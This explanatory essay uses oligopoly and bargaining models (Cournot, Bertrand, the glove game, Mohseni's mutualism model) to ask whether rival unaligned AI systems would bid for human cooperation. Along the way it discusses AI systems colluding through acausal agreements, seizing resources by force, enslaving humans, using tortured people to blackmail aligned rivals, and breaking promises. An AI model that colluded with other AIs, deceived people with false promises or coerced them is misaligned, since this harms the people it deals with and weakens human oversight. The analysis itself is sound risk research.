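# Would rival AI systems compete for humans as customers?

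## What is the claim that rival AI systems would compete for humans?

Some people who write about the risks of advanced AI think humans might benefit from competition between AI systems, as buyers usually benefit from competition between sellers. They imagine several powerful AI systems with different goals, none of which is reliably good for people. Each system is stronger than the humans it deals with, but if each could also gain something from human support, each would have a reason to offer humans better treatment than its rivals do. If that is right, humans could do tolerably well without making any single AI system trustworthy, though they would need several rival systems and something those systems want.

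The idea came up in June 2022 in a short exchange under Wentworth's *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. The post argues against a family of plans for AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them. These plans use one AI to oversee another, set two AIs to debate, or enlist an AI that may be trustworthy to help design a stronger one. Wentworth compared them to asking Godzilla to protect Japan from Mega-Godzilla, a joke he borrowed from James Mickens, who writes comedy about computing. He argued that such plans are brittle because people rely on the overseer to find problems they cannot spot themselves, so if it fails, nobody will notice those problems.

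One commenter argued the opposite from ordinary experience, writing that weaker and less sophisticated parties routinely do better when several stronger parties compete for their approval than when they face a monopoly or a cartel. In the commenter's examples, customers get better products from competing companies, which also go out of their way to prove that their products beat their rivals'. Even ruthless politicians treat citizens better when they can lose an election (the commenter cited the absence of famines). Small states do better when more than one superpower courts them. People who rely on science get more truth from scientists who sometimes refute one another than from an intellectual monopoly, and several sources with secret information are more reliable than one.

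This list mixes two benefits. The politicians and the superpowers illustrate better treatment, while the scientists and the secret sources illustrate better information. A person can have either without the other; a voter, for example, might know everything about two candidates who are both terrible. The examples are also all successes, chosen to make a point, and at least the one about small states can be tested against a long historical record.

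The commenter also answered the worry that two monsters are worse than one. A fair comparison holds the total amount of monster fixed, so the choice is between two copies of monster A, or a single A of double size, and one A plus one B. Having two different monsters adds no destructive power, and it lets humans decide the contest in favor of whichever is more helpful, then do the same with their successors. The argument needs AI systems with different goals because two copies of one system would presumably want the same things and have little reason to outbid each other.

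The reply compared rival AI systems to hundreds of fighting Godzillas, with humanity helping the ones it liked best. In such a fight, the writer said, humanity is "like an annoying fly buzzing around". Human help might give a monster a tiny advantage, but probably not enough to make up for the nuisance of trying not to step on people. The writer expected the same of AI systems at or somewhat past human level, because a mind that can copy itself cheaply would soon be so far ahead that human preferences would hardly matter. This assumes that such systems cost little to run once trained, which the writer thought likely.

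Nobody in this exchange denied that competition helps people who hold something valuable. They disagreed about how much humans would have to offer, relative to the resources an AI system would spend on treating them well. The argument about copying is strong for human labour, since a thousand cheap copies of a capable system could replace many workers. It is weaker for votes and permits, which copies cannot produce, although a system strong enough to ignore human institutions might not need either.

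### Which AI systems, and which rivalry

People use "competition between AIs" to mean several different things. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), gives a usable definition, in which the AI systems have different goals and each has only part of the power to make and carry out decisions in the world. None can destroy or control the others, and the arrangement lasts for a good while, though not forever. Humans are a third party outside the contest, weaker than any of the rivals.

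People disagree about whether rival AI systems would exist at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that the first AI project to reach superintelligence could disable its competitors and make its lead permanent, which would leave no rivals to play off against each other. Wu answers that a lead does not guarantee control. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, but it did not come to dominate the Soviet Union. A rival only has to become strong enough to resist the leader, which usually takes less time than catching up. A world of rivals is therefore possible but not necessarily likely, because the outcome depends on how fast the leader pulls away.

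Today's AI market is different. When OpenAI and Anthropic compete for a subscriber, the subscriber pays a company, and the AI system is the product. The subscriber does benefit, but from rivalry between firms run by people, under laws that people enforce. A commenter under *Godzilla Strategies* noted that humans already choose between AI systems in one way. During fine-tuning, the stage of training in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, people rate two or more responses and the training favours the kind they prefer. The commenter added that humans could lose this position later. For now, however, humans fully control the selection, and the candidates offer nothing in return for being chosen.

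In an older picture, each AI system works for somebody. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes companies and nations that cannot agree on one shared system, so each builds its own. The systems compete because the people behind them have different values. The outcome depends on whose values those are, and the systems may even decide to cooperate to protect the people they serve. Humans in this picture are employers who benefit because their own system is loyal to them, and people without a system may get nothing. The claim that AI systems would compete for humans as customers is supposed to work even if no system is loyal to anybody or cares about them, which makes it attractive to people who doubt that alignment will succeed.

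The situation is different again when only some of the AI systems are aligned with humans. In August 2022 a LessWrong member followed up Wentworth's post with *Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy*, which invited readers to rank several futures in which all AI systems have about the same cognitive power. One future had a single system with a 10% chance of being aligned. The others had one aligned system among ten, ten among a hundred, or a thousand among ten thousand. The hope was that the aligned systems would work toward the same goal while the rest pursued many different ones. One respondent gave the single system almost a 10% chance of leaving humanity alive and the larger groups roughly none. Another feared war between the AI systems, in which the unaligned ones would have an incentive to torture people in order to blackmail the systems that cared about them. These are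 guesses with no model behind them, but the blackmail case shows that rivalry can harm humans by making them valuable as hostages.

Rivalry could also protect humans without any trade. Wu suggests that one AI system might block another's attempt to exterminate humanity because it expects its opponent to benefit more, or that the systems might be too busy with each other to bother with people. He quotes a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight and the fisherman profits. Like the fisherman, humans would be relying on luck and would have no way to ask for more. The claim that AI systems would compete for humans as customers is more ambitious, because it implies that humans would have something to bargain with.

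### What humans would be trading

Patronage is the general word for whatever humans can give to one AI system and withhold from another. It comes in three forms.

- **Money.** A hospital pays one AI system, and not its rival, to run its scheduling.
- **Recognition**, meaning human acceptance of an AI system's authority or legal standing, through votes, laws, treaties or plain obedience. A parliament passes a law that lets one AI system own property.
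- **Access rights**, meaning permission to use things humans control, such as data centres, power, networks, data or official credentials. A utility connects one AI system's computers to the grid and leaves another's waiting.

To be customers, humans must be able to withhold their business as well as give it. If every AI system taxed them by force, they would be paying but would not be customers. Another commenter in the 2022 thread pointed out that competition between the powerful can let weaker parties extract value, but can also lead the powerful to exploit them more ruthlessly. The commenter thought the outcome depends on whether the weaker parties can choose between the stronger ones, and was not confident that humanity would be able to.

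Surplus is the total gain from a trade, which the two sides divide between them. Suppose a town controls a site beside a dam, with plenty of cheap power. The site is worth 100 (the units do not matter) to an AI system that would run computers there, and the town would lose 20 by giving it up, so a deal creates a surplus of 80. If the AI system provides medical care in return that is worth 30 to the town, and loses 30 by providing it, the town gets 10 of the surplus and the AI system gets 70.

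One can describe this deal as the AI system selling medical care to the town in exchange for a permit, or as the town selling a permit to the AI system in exchange for medical care. The numbers are the same in both descriptions. A rival AI system would compete by offering more medical care for the same permit, whether one calls that a better deal from a seller or a higher bid from a buyer. The comparison with customers is therefore a little loose, since humans in this example look more like landlords, but this doesn't hurt the argument. Under either description, the question is who keeps the surplus.

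That depends partly on each side's outside option, which is what it gets if there is no deal. A town that can turn away every AI system and rely on its own clinic has a better outside option than a town whose last doctor retired years ago. If the town with the dam faces a single AI system that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the town may get care worth 21 and keep 1 of the 80. If the site is worth 90 to a second AI system and the two really bid against each other, the price rises to about 90 and the town keeps about 70. Economists use models of price competition to work out when bidding goes that far.

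The danger to the town at this point is collusion. Rivals collude when they act together to avoid bidding against each other, and a group that does this is a cartel. They do not need an explicit agreement. If two AI systems each offer the town 21 because each expects the other to do the same, they are colluding even if they have never exchanged a message.

### What has to be true

For the claim to hold, at least three things have to be true of the rival AI systems:

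1. They want something from humans.
2. They bid for it separately.
3. They cannot get it more cheaply another way.

"Want" here means only that a system acts so as to get the thing. Nothing hangs on whether it has feelings about it.

The reply about the buzzing fly is an objection to the idea that AI systems would want much from humans. Suppose the site by the dam is worth only 25 to any AI system, and the town loses 20 by giving it up. The surplus is then 5, and the town can't gain more than that however many systems bid, because competition only determines how the surplus is divided. If operating without poisoning the town's water reduces the site's value to an AI system by 10, a deal that keeps the water clean is worth only 15 to it. That is less than the town loses, so no such deal is possible.

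Rivals can fail to bid against each other even when the prize is large. If both hold their offers at 21, the town is no better off than it was with one AI system. Wentworth listed among the known dangers that two AIs might make an "acausal agreement", in which each works out what the other would accept and acts on it without communicating. A commenter in the same thread also warned against relying on separate AI systems to behave independently. Neither showed that AI systems would do this, and rivals with opposed goals have reasons to break such an agreement. Still, the argument that rivals would compete needs a reason to expect them to bid independently.

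If both AI systems can build an equally good site in the desert for 30, neither will pay the town more than 30 for the site by the dam. The town values that site at 20, so it gains at most 10. The town does worse if the AI systems can use force. In Wu's worst case, AI systems enslave humans because they still find them useful. Suppose either AI system could seize the town's site at a cost of 5. The town's consent then saves it only 5, so it will offer no more than that. The town may well accept, because if it refuses, it loses the site and gets nothing. It ends up 15 worse off than if no AI system had come, and a second AI system with the same power to seize the site does not raise the offer.

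## How does competition between sellers benefit buyers?

Competition helps buyers because a seller with rivals loses customers when it asks for too much. Economists have two standard models of how far this pushes prices down, and their results differ greatly when there are only two sellers. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published the older model in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838). The other is named after Joseph Bertrand, also a French mathematician, who reviewed Cournot's book in 1883.

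Suppose that AI systems sell hours of medical advice, and that each additional hour costs 20 to supply (the marginal cost). The buyer who values an hour most would pay almost 100 for it, the next slightly less, and so on, so if sellers offer Q hours in total, they can sell them all at a price of P = 100 − Q. The price here is in money, but people could also offer permits or votes in exchange.

*The "Cournot-Bertrand Debate"* (Magnan de Bornier, 1992) quotes Cournot's example of a single seller, a man who owns a mineral spring with healing properties found nowhere else. The man could ask 100 francs a litre, but he would soon see how few people paid it and lower the price until his profit was as large as possible. For the AI system, that price is 60. It sells 40 hours and makes a profit of 40 on each, or 1,600 in total. At 59 it would sell one more hour, and at 61 it would make 1 more on each,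 but either way its total profit would fall to 1,599.

Buyers gain something even from this monopolist. The buyer who values an hour most pays 60 for an hour worth nearly 100, while the last buyer gains almost nothing. The average gain is 20 per hour over 40 hours, so the buyers' surplus (what the hours are worth to them minus what they pay) is 800.

### Sellers who choose quantities

Cournot then added a second spring with identical water and a different owner. Each owner takes the other's output as given and picks the output that earns him the most.

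If sellers A and B in the example supply a and b hours, A's profit is a × (100 − a − b − 20). For a fixed b, this is largest when a = (80 − b)/2. By the same reasoning, B's best choice is b = (80 − a)/2.

Suppose A and B begin by sharing the monopoly, with each selling 20 hours at a price of 60 and making a profit of 800. If B stays at 20, A does better by supplying 30. The price falls to 50, A earns 900 and B earns only 600. B's best reply is to supply 25, which lowers the price to 45 and A's profit to 750, less than the 800 it started with. Cournot wrote that a seller who increases its output in this way will "soon be punished for his mistake". But the price does not return to the monopoly level. A's next best reply is 27.5, B's is then 26.25, and the steps get smaller until both supply 26.67. Neither can then gain by changing its output alone, which economists call an equilibrium. Together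 they sell 53.33 hours at a price of 46.67, and the buyers' surplus is about 1,422.

Cournot also found that the price keeps falling as the number of sellers grows. With n equal sellers in this example, the price is (100 + 20n)/(n + 1).

| Number of sellers | Price | Buyers' surplus | Profit of all sellers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.00 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 46.67 | 1,422 | 1,422 |
| 3 | 40.00 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
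| 5 | 33.33 | 2,222 | 889 |
| 10 | 27.27 | 2,645 | 529 |
| 100 | 20.79 | 3,137 | 63 |

The price approaches the marginal cost of 20, and the buyers' surplus approaches 3,200. The total gain also grows, from 2,400 under monopoly to almost 3,200, because competition adds sales. The monopolist left 40 hours unsold that buyers valued above their cost. In the example of the site by the dam, there was only one thing to trade, so competition could only change who kept the surplus.

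### Sellers who choose prices

Bertrand objected that an owner could gain much more by cutting his price than by adjusting his output. If both owners charge the same price and one lowers his slightly, he attracts practically all the buyers and doubles his revenue, as long as the other doesn't cut his price too.

When A and B share the market at the monopoly price of 60, each earns 800. If B cuts its price to 59, it sells 41 hours and earns 1,599, while A sells nothing. A can respond by charging 58 and earn 1,596. Each seller has a reason to undercut the other at any price above the cost of 20. Even at 21, a seller with the whole market earns 79, while one with no customers earns nothing. At 20, neither seller gains by changing its price, since it would lose money on every hour if it charged less and lose all its customers if it charged more. Buyers therefore get 80 hours at 20 each, for a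 surplus of 3,200. Two sellers are enough to bring the price down to cost, so a third would not lower it further.

Economists now call this result Bertrand competition, though Bertrand did not state it. He wrote that there was "no limit to the downward movement" and concluded that Cournot's problem had no solution. Magnan de Bornier reads Bertrand as thinking that the owners would end up joining forces. The American economist Irving Fisher was the first to say, in 1898, that sellers who took each other's prices as fixed would undercut each other until no profit remained. Fisher didn't believe that real sellers behave like this. He wrote that no businessman assumes his rival's output or price will stay constant, any more than a chess player assumes his opponent won't interfere with his plans.

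Fisher's complaint applies to both models if they are read as describing sellers who react move by move and never learn. They can also be read as describing the outcome when each seller correctly predicts the other's choice, which doesn't require the sellers to be naive. Under either reading, a seller gains more from competing aggressively in Bertrand's model than in Cournot's. In Cournot's model, a seller who expands output lowers the price of everything it sells, so it soon stops expanding. In Bertrand's, a seller who slightly undercuts its rival wins all of the rival's customers.

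People who argue that rival AI systems would compete for humans as customers often seem to have two or three rivals in mind. With two sellers, buyers get 44% of the maximum possible benefit in Cournot's model and all of it in Bertrand's. So anyone who thinks two rival AI systems would be enough to get humans a very good deal is assuming something close to Bertrand competition.

### When buyers have little to offer

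Suppose buyers become poorer, so that the keenest can pay only 40 instead of almost 100, and P = 40 − Q. A monopolist now charges 30 and sells 10 hours, for a buyers' surplus of 50. Two Cournot sellers charge 26.67, and the surplus is about 89. Two Bertrand sellers, the fiercest possible competitors, charge 20, and the surplus is 200. That is four times what buyers now get from a monopolist, but a quarter of what they got from one when they were richer.

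If no buyer can pay more than 20, and an hour costs at least that much to supply, the buyers' surplus is zero regardless of the number of sellers.

Demand here depends on what buyers can give in return, not just on what they need. A patient may badly need medical advice but create no demand for it if they have nothing to offer. If people lost their incomes, or the things they controlled stopped being useful to AI systems, demand would fall even though people needed as much as before.

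Lower costs benefit buyers. If an hour costs 5 to supply instead of 20, buyers who can pay at most 20 get a surplus of 112.5 from two Bertrand sellers. So if AI systems become very cheap to run, people with little to offer could still afford something, though the Godzilla skeptic took the same low costs as a reason why humans would hardly matter.

But a seller's cost includes what it gives up to make the sale, which can be worth more than the electricity it uses. If an AI system could use the computing power for an hour of medical advice to pursue its own goals instead, and that use is worth $30 to it, then the advice costs it at least $30. It will turn down a customer who can pay only $20, and so will every rival in the same position. I would not infer much about what such systems would charge from the falling price of running AI models today, because the companies that rent out models don't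 weigh each sale against the model's own goals.

### Where the price war stops short

The Bertrand result assumes identical products, sellers with equal costs and enough capacity, informed buyers who can switch freely, and a single round of play. These are strong assumptions, and some matter more for AI than others.

Capacity is probably the most important. In 1897 the economist Francis Edgeworth considered two springs that together could not supply everyone who wanted water at cost, and argued that the price would never settle. His argument also applies to the example. Suppose A and B can each supply at most 40 hours, just enough together to meet demand at a price of 20. If B charges 25, it sells all 40 of its hours and turns some buyers away. A can then sell to those buyers without undercutting B. If the buyers willing to pay the most have gone to B, A does best at a price of 40, where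 it sells 20 hours and makes a profit of 400.

Once A is at 40, though, B can raise its price to 39, still sell all 40 hours and earn 760. The two then undercut each other again until the price falls to about 30. A seller that sells all its hours at 30 earns 400, the same as it would earn by going back up to 40 and serving the buyers its rival has no capacity for, so it gains nothing by cutting further. One of them goes back up and the process repeats. Economists now usually describe each seller as picking its price at random within this range, since a rival could undercut any price it could predict. Either way, the price stays well above 20, even though the two sellers offer identical products and together have enough capacity to meet all the demand at cost.

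Edgeworth took the sellers' capacities as given, but Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, let the sellers choose them. Each seller decides how much capacity to build and sees what the other has built, and then both set prices. Under fairly mild assumptions about demand, the only outcome is Cournot's, even though the sellers compete on price.

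Suppose the cost of 20 consists of 15 for building an hour's worth of capacity and 5 for running it, and each seller builds capacity of 26.67. In the second stage, both can charge 46.67 and sell everything they have. A seller that cuts its price gains nothing because it has no more hours to sell, so the limited capacity prevents a price war. A seller that raises its price loses more from lower sales than it gains from the higher price. Neither wants to build more, since extra capacity would push down the price of all its other hours.

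Kreps and Scheinkman found that capacity doesn't have to be expensive for this to work, as long as each extra unit costs something, so splitting the cost into 1 for building and 19 for running gives the same result. If both sellers already had enough capacity for the whole market, the price would fall to cost, as in Bertrand's model. Kreps and Scheinkman did not offer their model as an accurate picture of any real industry, and they noted that real rivals compete repeatedly, which can change the outcome a great deal.

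For AI systems, capacity mostly means computing power. Anyone who has a model can copy it almost for free, but every copy needs chips and electricity to run, which limits how many customers an AI system can serve. A rival whose data centres are full cannot take over its competitor's customers, however good its offer.

### When one seller is ahead

Equal costs are also a strong assumption. Suppose A still supplies an hour for 20 but B needs 30. If they compete on price, A charges just under 30 and gets all the customers, because B would lose money by matching that price. A earns about 700, and the buyers' surplus is about 2,450. B sells nothing, but buyers still benefit from its presence, because A would charge 60 without it. If a third seller enters with a cost of 25, the price falls to about 25. In general, the price settles near the second-lowest cost, unless that cost is above the monopoly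 price.

A more capable AI system has a cost advantage over its rivals. If it can do a job with half the computing power its rival needs, it can charge almost twice its own cost before it risks losing customers. If the rival's cost is higher than the price a monopolist would choose, the more capable system can charge that monopoly price. A second AI system therefore holds prices down only if it is good enough that humans could credibly switch to it.

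In Cournot's model the weaker seller keeps part of the market. With costs of 20 and 30, A supplies 30 hours and B supplies 20, at a price of 50. In this model too, B drops out once its cost reaches 60. Buyers do worse than under price competition between the same two sellers. The outcome is also wasteful, because B spends 200 more on its hours than A would have. Cournot noticed this waste and argued that a monopolist who owned several mines would run the cheapest ones and leave the rest idle, while the weakest of several competitors keeps working as long as it makes any profit. He still thought that buyers would pay less under competition.

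Fierce price competition can also deter sellers from entering a market if they must first pay a one-time cost, such as the cost of training a model. Suppose training costs 100. Two Bertrand sellers charge 20 an hour, make nothing on their sales and never recover the 100. A second seller who foresees this will not enter, which leaves buyers with a monopolist charging 60. If the sellers expected Cournot competition instead, up to seven of them could each recover the 100, and with seven the price would be 30. So buyers can end up worse off when potential sellers expect fiercer competition. This affects how many AI systems people would build, but once several exist, their training costs are already spent and don't keep the price up.

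### Different products, and buyers who cannot leave

Price competition is also weaker when the products differ. Suppose some hospitals would pay 10 more for A's advice than for B's because A is better at reading scans. If B charges 20, A can charge those hospitals almost 30 without losing them. B may have its own loyal customers and charge them more too. Neither has much reason to cut prices to win customers who would need a large discount to switch.

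Rival AI systems can offer the same product even if they have different goals, as the argument requires. Two systems that want entirely different things could still give the same medical advice, just as two grocers can sell the same flour to pay for different hobbies. The difference in goals matters more when the deal itself involves those goals. A promise to leave a town's river alone might barely interfere with one system's goals but seriously interfere with another's, so the two would also have unequal costs.

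The other assumptions concern buyers and time. If people can't tell which AI system offers them more, a better offer wins few customers, so sellers have little reason to make one. If a hospital would have to spend 15 rebuilding its records to switch to a rival, its current system can charge up to 15 more than the rival. And if the same sellers compete repeatedly, each can keep its price high for fear that the other would respond to a price cut with its own. Cournot thought only "a formal engagement" could keep sellers at the monopoly price, but the sellers in his model considered only their next move.

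### Which model fits AI systems?

Kreps and Scheinkman thought it "witless" to argue in the abstract about whether Cournot or Bertrand was right, since the answer depends on the details of the market. For AI systems, I think the answer depends mainly on how much spare computing power the rivals have and how quickly they can add more.

Bertrand's model fits best when several AI systems can do the same job about equally well and have idle chips. Each could then serve a rival's customers immediately, so even two systems could push the price down close to cost. Cournot's model fits better when computing power is scarce, or when rivals decide years ahead how many data centres to build and can see what the others are building. Both models could apply to the same systems at different times. The systems might compete on price this month with the chips they have, then build less next year to avoid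 another price war.

Over the longer run I lean toward Cournot competition, because data centres take time to build and each additional one is expensive. An AI system with its own goals would also rarely have idle chips, since it could always use them itself. If that is right, the number of rivals matters a good deal. Going from two to five equal sellers in the example raises the buyers' surplus from 1,422 to 2,222, while the same change would make no difference under Bertrand competition.

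A single permit or site is different. Only one AI system can get the site by the dam, so the winner takes everything, as in Bertrand's model. The town got about 90 from two bidders because bidding raises the price to roughly the most the loser would pay, just as competition between sellers lowers it to roughly the second-lowest cost. The winner still needs enough spare capacity to provide the medical care it promised the town.

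## What must humans hold for rival bidding to pay them?

The town by the dam did well because two AI systems wanted a site that only it could supply. If the next town upriver had also had a dam, the AI systems might have paid much less. Game theorists use a toy example called the glove game to work out how much depends on which side of a trade is scarcer.

### The glove game

Each player in the game owns one glove, either left or right. A pair is worth 1 and a single glove is worth nothing. Suppose AI systems A and B each hold a left glove, and a group of humans holds the only right glove, which could stand for a permit that nobody else can issue.

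If the humans team up with A and keep 0.6, A gets 0.4. B has nothing, so it would gain by offering the humans 0.7 and keeping 0.3. A can then offer 0.8. As long as the humans are getting less than 1, whichever AI system lacks a partner can gain by offering them a little more, so the bidding stops only when the humans get everything.

Wolitzky (2022), in *Bargaining and Intermediation in Networks*, a lecture at MIT, reaches this result without tracing each offer. A division is stable if no group of players could do better by trading among themselves, and economists call the set of stable divisions the core. The humans and B can trade without A, so in a stable division they must get at least 1 between them. Since there is only 1 to divide, A gets nothing. B gets nothing either, because the humans can also trade with A alone.

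Now suppose a second group of humans also has a right glove, so everyone can find a partner. The two human groups must get the same amount, because if one got 0.6 and the other 0.4, the AI system paying 0.6 could offer the second group 0.5 and both would gain. But that amount can be anything from 0 to 1, so the humans might still do well but are no longer guaranteed to.

If a third human group has a right glove, one of the three groups must go without a partner, and it would rather accept 0.1 than get nothing. The others have to match that offer or lose their own partners, so the groups undercut each other until the price reaches 0. The humans now have three gloves instead of one, and they get nothing for any of them. *The Intermediate Set and Limiting Superdifferential for Coalition Games* (2015) gives the formula for any number of gloves. Whenever one kind of glove is scarcer, its owners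 get the whole gain, even if there are 1,000 of that kind and 1,001 of the other.

Something close to this extreme result holds even when the gloves are not identical. *An Approximate "Law of One Price" in Random Assignment Games* (2014) models workers and firms whose value to each other varies at random from pair to pair. If there are slightly more workers than firms, the workers' share of the surplus shrinks towards zero as the market grows, even under the stable division that is best for them. Ordinary variety therefore gives workers little protection. A group with something truly unusual to offer would do better, because it would in effect be selling a different kind of glove.

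In laboratory versions of these games, outcomes are less lopsided than the theory predicts. Wolitzky reports that players on the scarce side get about 0.8 or 0.9, and those on the plentiful side about 0.05 or 0.1. In simpler experiments where one person makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, people usually reject splits more uneven than 70:30. Wolitzky suggests that they may enjoy punishing a stingy offer, especially when doing so costs them only $10. An AI system might not share that enjoyment, and a city would find it harder to refuse the only medicine on offer than a volunteer would to refuse $10.

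### What the AI systems could do alone

In the glove game, an AI system without a human partner produces nothing. Real AI systems could probably do a good deal alone, and humans had something of their own before AI. Mohseni's preprint *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) includes both in a simple model. Mohseni asks when humans and AI systems could both be better off than they would be without each other, even if the AI systems do not care about humans. Biologists call such a relationship mutualism.

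The model starts with one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Humans get a share x and an AI system gets the rest, 1 − x. The AI system's output, measured by its own goal, is

- κ(1 − x) if x is at least x̄
- κθ(1 − x) if x is less than x̄

Here κ is the AI system's capability, or how much it produces per unit of resources. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output it could produce without human cooperation. If humans stop cooperating, an AI system with θ = 0.5 loses half its output and one with θ = 1 loses none. The threshold x̄ is the smallest share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going.

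Humans get a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of resources and s is how productive those resources are in their hands. The payoff approaches 1 as their share grows, but each increase helps less than the last. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their baseline payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI makes resources more productive, so humans can match that baseline with a smaller share, x_h = 1/s.

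If s = 5 and x̄ = 0.04, humans need 20% of all resources to be as well off as before AI, and 4% to keep working. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

### How high the bids go

Suppose A and B both have κ = 100 and θ = 0.5, and humans can work with only one of them. The AI system that wins their cooperation at a share x produces 100(1 − x), while the other works alone and produces 50.

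If A offers humans 0.3, it will produce 70 and B will produce 50. B would rather win at 0.4 and produce 60, so it raises the bid. A would then rather win at 0.45 and produce 55. Neither will offer more than 0.5, because the winner would then produce less than the loser. In general, the bidding stops when κ(1 − x) = κθ, which gives x = 1 − θ.

Mohseni states this result as Remark 9. It is Bertrand competition with AI systems as buyers, and the scarce side gets the whole gain, as in the glove game, except that the gain is now 1 − θ instead of 1. The result requires 1 − θ to be at least x̄, since an AI system has no reason to offer humans a share too small to keep their help going.

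The table gives the human payoff for several levels of independence. The last column is for a single AI system with full bargaining power. Both payoff columns assume that humans would do even worse if they refused the deal.

| Independence θ | Share that rivals pay | Human payoff with rivals | Human payoff with a single AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
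| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

At θ = 0.5, competition makes a very large difference to humans. At θ = 0.8, it only brings them back to where they were before AI, and at θ = 0.95 it gives them almost no benefit. Above θ = 0.96, no AI system would pay even the 4% needed to keep human work going, so there is no deal to compete over.

The decline is also uneven. Humans lose only 0.06 as independence rises from 0.2 to 0.5, but 0.41 as it rises from 0.8 to 0.95. The unevenness comes from the assumption that extra resources matter less to people who already have plenty. If that assumption is roughly right, people could lose most of their bargaining position before they felt much worse off.

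In this result, a very capable AI system that depends on humans would pay them as large a share as a weak one, because doubling its capability, κ, doubles what it gets whether it wins or loses. Mohseni assumes that more capable systems will also be more independent, which seems likely, but a data centre full of very capable systems could still depend on human electricians for a while.

### The limit on any exchange

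Mohseni's Proposition 1 uses the same calculation to derive a general limit on exchange. An AI system that cares only about its own output will give up at most the share that human cooperation adds, which is 1 − θ. Both sides can therefore end up above their baselines only if 1 − θ is larger than x_h, so that humans gain, and larger than x̄, so that their work continues. In the example, θ must be below 0.8.

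So humans can be useful to AI systems and still end up poorer than before. At θ = 0.9, an AI system would lose a tenth of its output without humans, which could be a huge amount. But humans need a fifth of all resources to match their old standard of living, and no AI system will pay more than a tenth for them, however many rivals are bidding.

Humans can be better off if AI makes the resources they keep much more productive. With s = 20, they need only 5% to match the baseline, so an exchange can leave them better off as long as θ is below 0.95. But higher productivity only reduces the share humans need. It doesn't give an AI system a reason to pay them if they add nothing to its output.

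### What a single AI system pays

If an AI system has no rival, the price depends on bargaining power, which Mohseni uses to mean advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to an offer. Patience alone can matter a great deal. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, which Wolitzky presents, two sides take turns making offers until one accepts. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 20% for humans but only 1% for the AI system. If the AI system makes the first offer, it keeps about 96% of the gain, and humans accept at once because they would lose more by waiting.

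Proposition 2 covers the extreme case in which the AI system has all the bargaining power and pays humans as little as it can while still getting their cooperation. In the example, a share of 0.04 keeps humans working and gives them a payoff of 0.18. They accept if their outside option is below 0.18, meaning they would lose more than about 71% of their baseline payoff if bargaining broke down. If they would lose only half, their outside option would be 0.32, and the AI system would have to pay them a share of about 0.08.

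Even without a war, humans could have a terrible outside option. In Mohseni's example, an AI system outbids them for land, energy and materials. They might then accept a deal that leaves them far worse off than before AI, because they could no longer go back to their old lives. The deal could be peaceful and even efficient. Bargaining only protects people from ending up below their outside option, which could itself be below the pre-AI baseline.

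Mohseni also ran the single-AI model on 16,384 combinations of parameter values. In 62.3% of them, some division would have left both sides above their baselines even if the AI system did not care about humans at all. The bargain the two sides reached left both above their baselines in only 36.8% of the combinations, and Mohseni attributes the difference to the AI system's bargaining power. By Remark 9, rival bidders would have put humans above their baseline in all of the 62.3%, and could not have done so in the rest. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not forecasts, but they suggest that competition could fix a large part of the problem, though far from all of it.

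### When humans compete with each other

So far, the humans in Mohseni's model have bargained as a single group. In Proposition 8, one AI system can get the same input from any of several identical human groups. Suppose either of two towns could host the AI system's computers, and each town would have a payoff of 0.3 without a deal. The towns undercut each other until the winner gets 0.3, the same as it would have had without a deal.

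The result holds however badly the AI system needs a town. Even at θ = 0, when it can produce nothing alone, it has no reason to pay one town more than the other would accept. If the towns have different outside options, say 0.2 and 0.4, the town with the lower option wins and gets at most 0.4, which is still below the baseline of 0.63. In general, the winning town gets no more than the second-lowest outside option.

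Remark 9 has several AI systems and one human seller, while Proposition 8 has one AI system and several human sellers. Neither result covers the case of several of both, which is probably what the real world would have. The glove game suggests comparing how much each side can supply with how much the other wants, rather than comparing the number of participants on each side. For example, if two countries could each power every AI system's data centres, the supply of power would exceed demand even with only two sellers.

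Rival bidding does little for people who sell something common. Millions of people can check a translation, so an AI system that needs a few thousand of them can pay very little. A firm that makes an essential machine nobody else can make is in a much better position, but the money goes to the firm's owners, and most people aren't among them.

### The conditions

For humans as a group to get the price in Remark 9, the AI systems have to bid separately, which copies of one model or systems run by one developer might not do. On the human side, the bidding works only under these conditions:

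1. Humans hold something that at least two AI systems want. The runner-up determines the price, as it did for the site by the dam. If A has θ = 0.5 and B has θ = 0.8, B drops out at a share of 0.2, and A wins by paying slightly more than that, although it would have paid up to 0.5.
2. The AI systems cannot make it or take it more cheaply. Otherwise the cheaper route caps their bids, as it did when they could seize the town's site.
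3. Humans can withhold it. An AI system won't pay for cooperation that it would get anyway.
4. Humans can choose between offers and judge which is better. Otherwise a higher bid wins nothing.
5. The winner keeps its promises. If breaking a promise costs nothing, an AI system that intends to pay 0.05 can promise 0.9 and beat an honest rival that stops at 0.5.
6. Human suppliers don't undercut each other, whether because there is only one or because they bargain jointly.

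All six conditions have to hold at once. If only the fifth fails, competition can do harm, because rivals that can break promises freely have a strong incentive to outdo each other in making them, while a single AI system has little need to exaggerate. Payment in advance helps protect humans, and so does providing a service they can stop supplying when the payments stop. A permit that nobody can revoke doesn't give them that protection.

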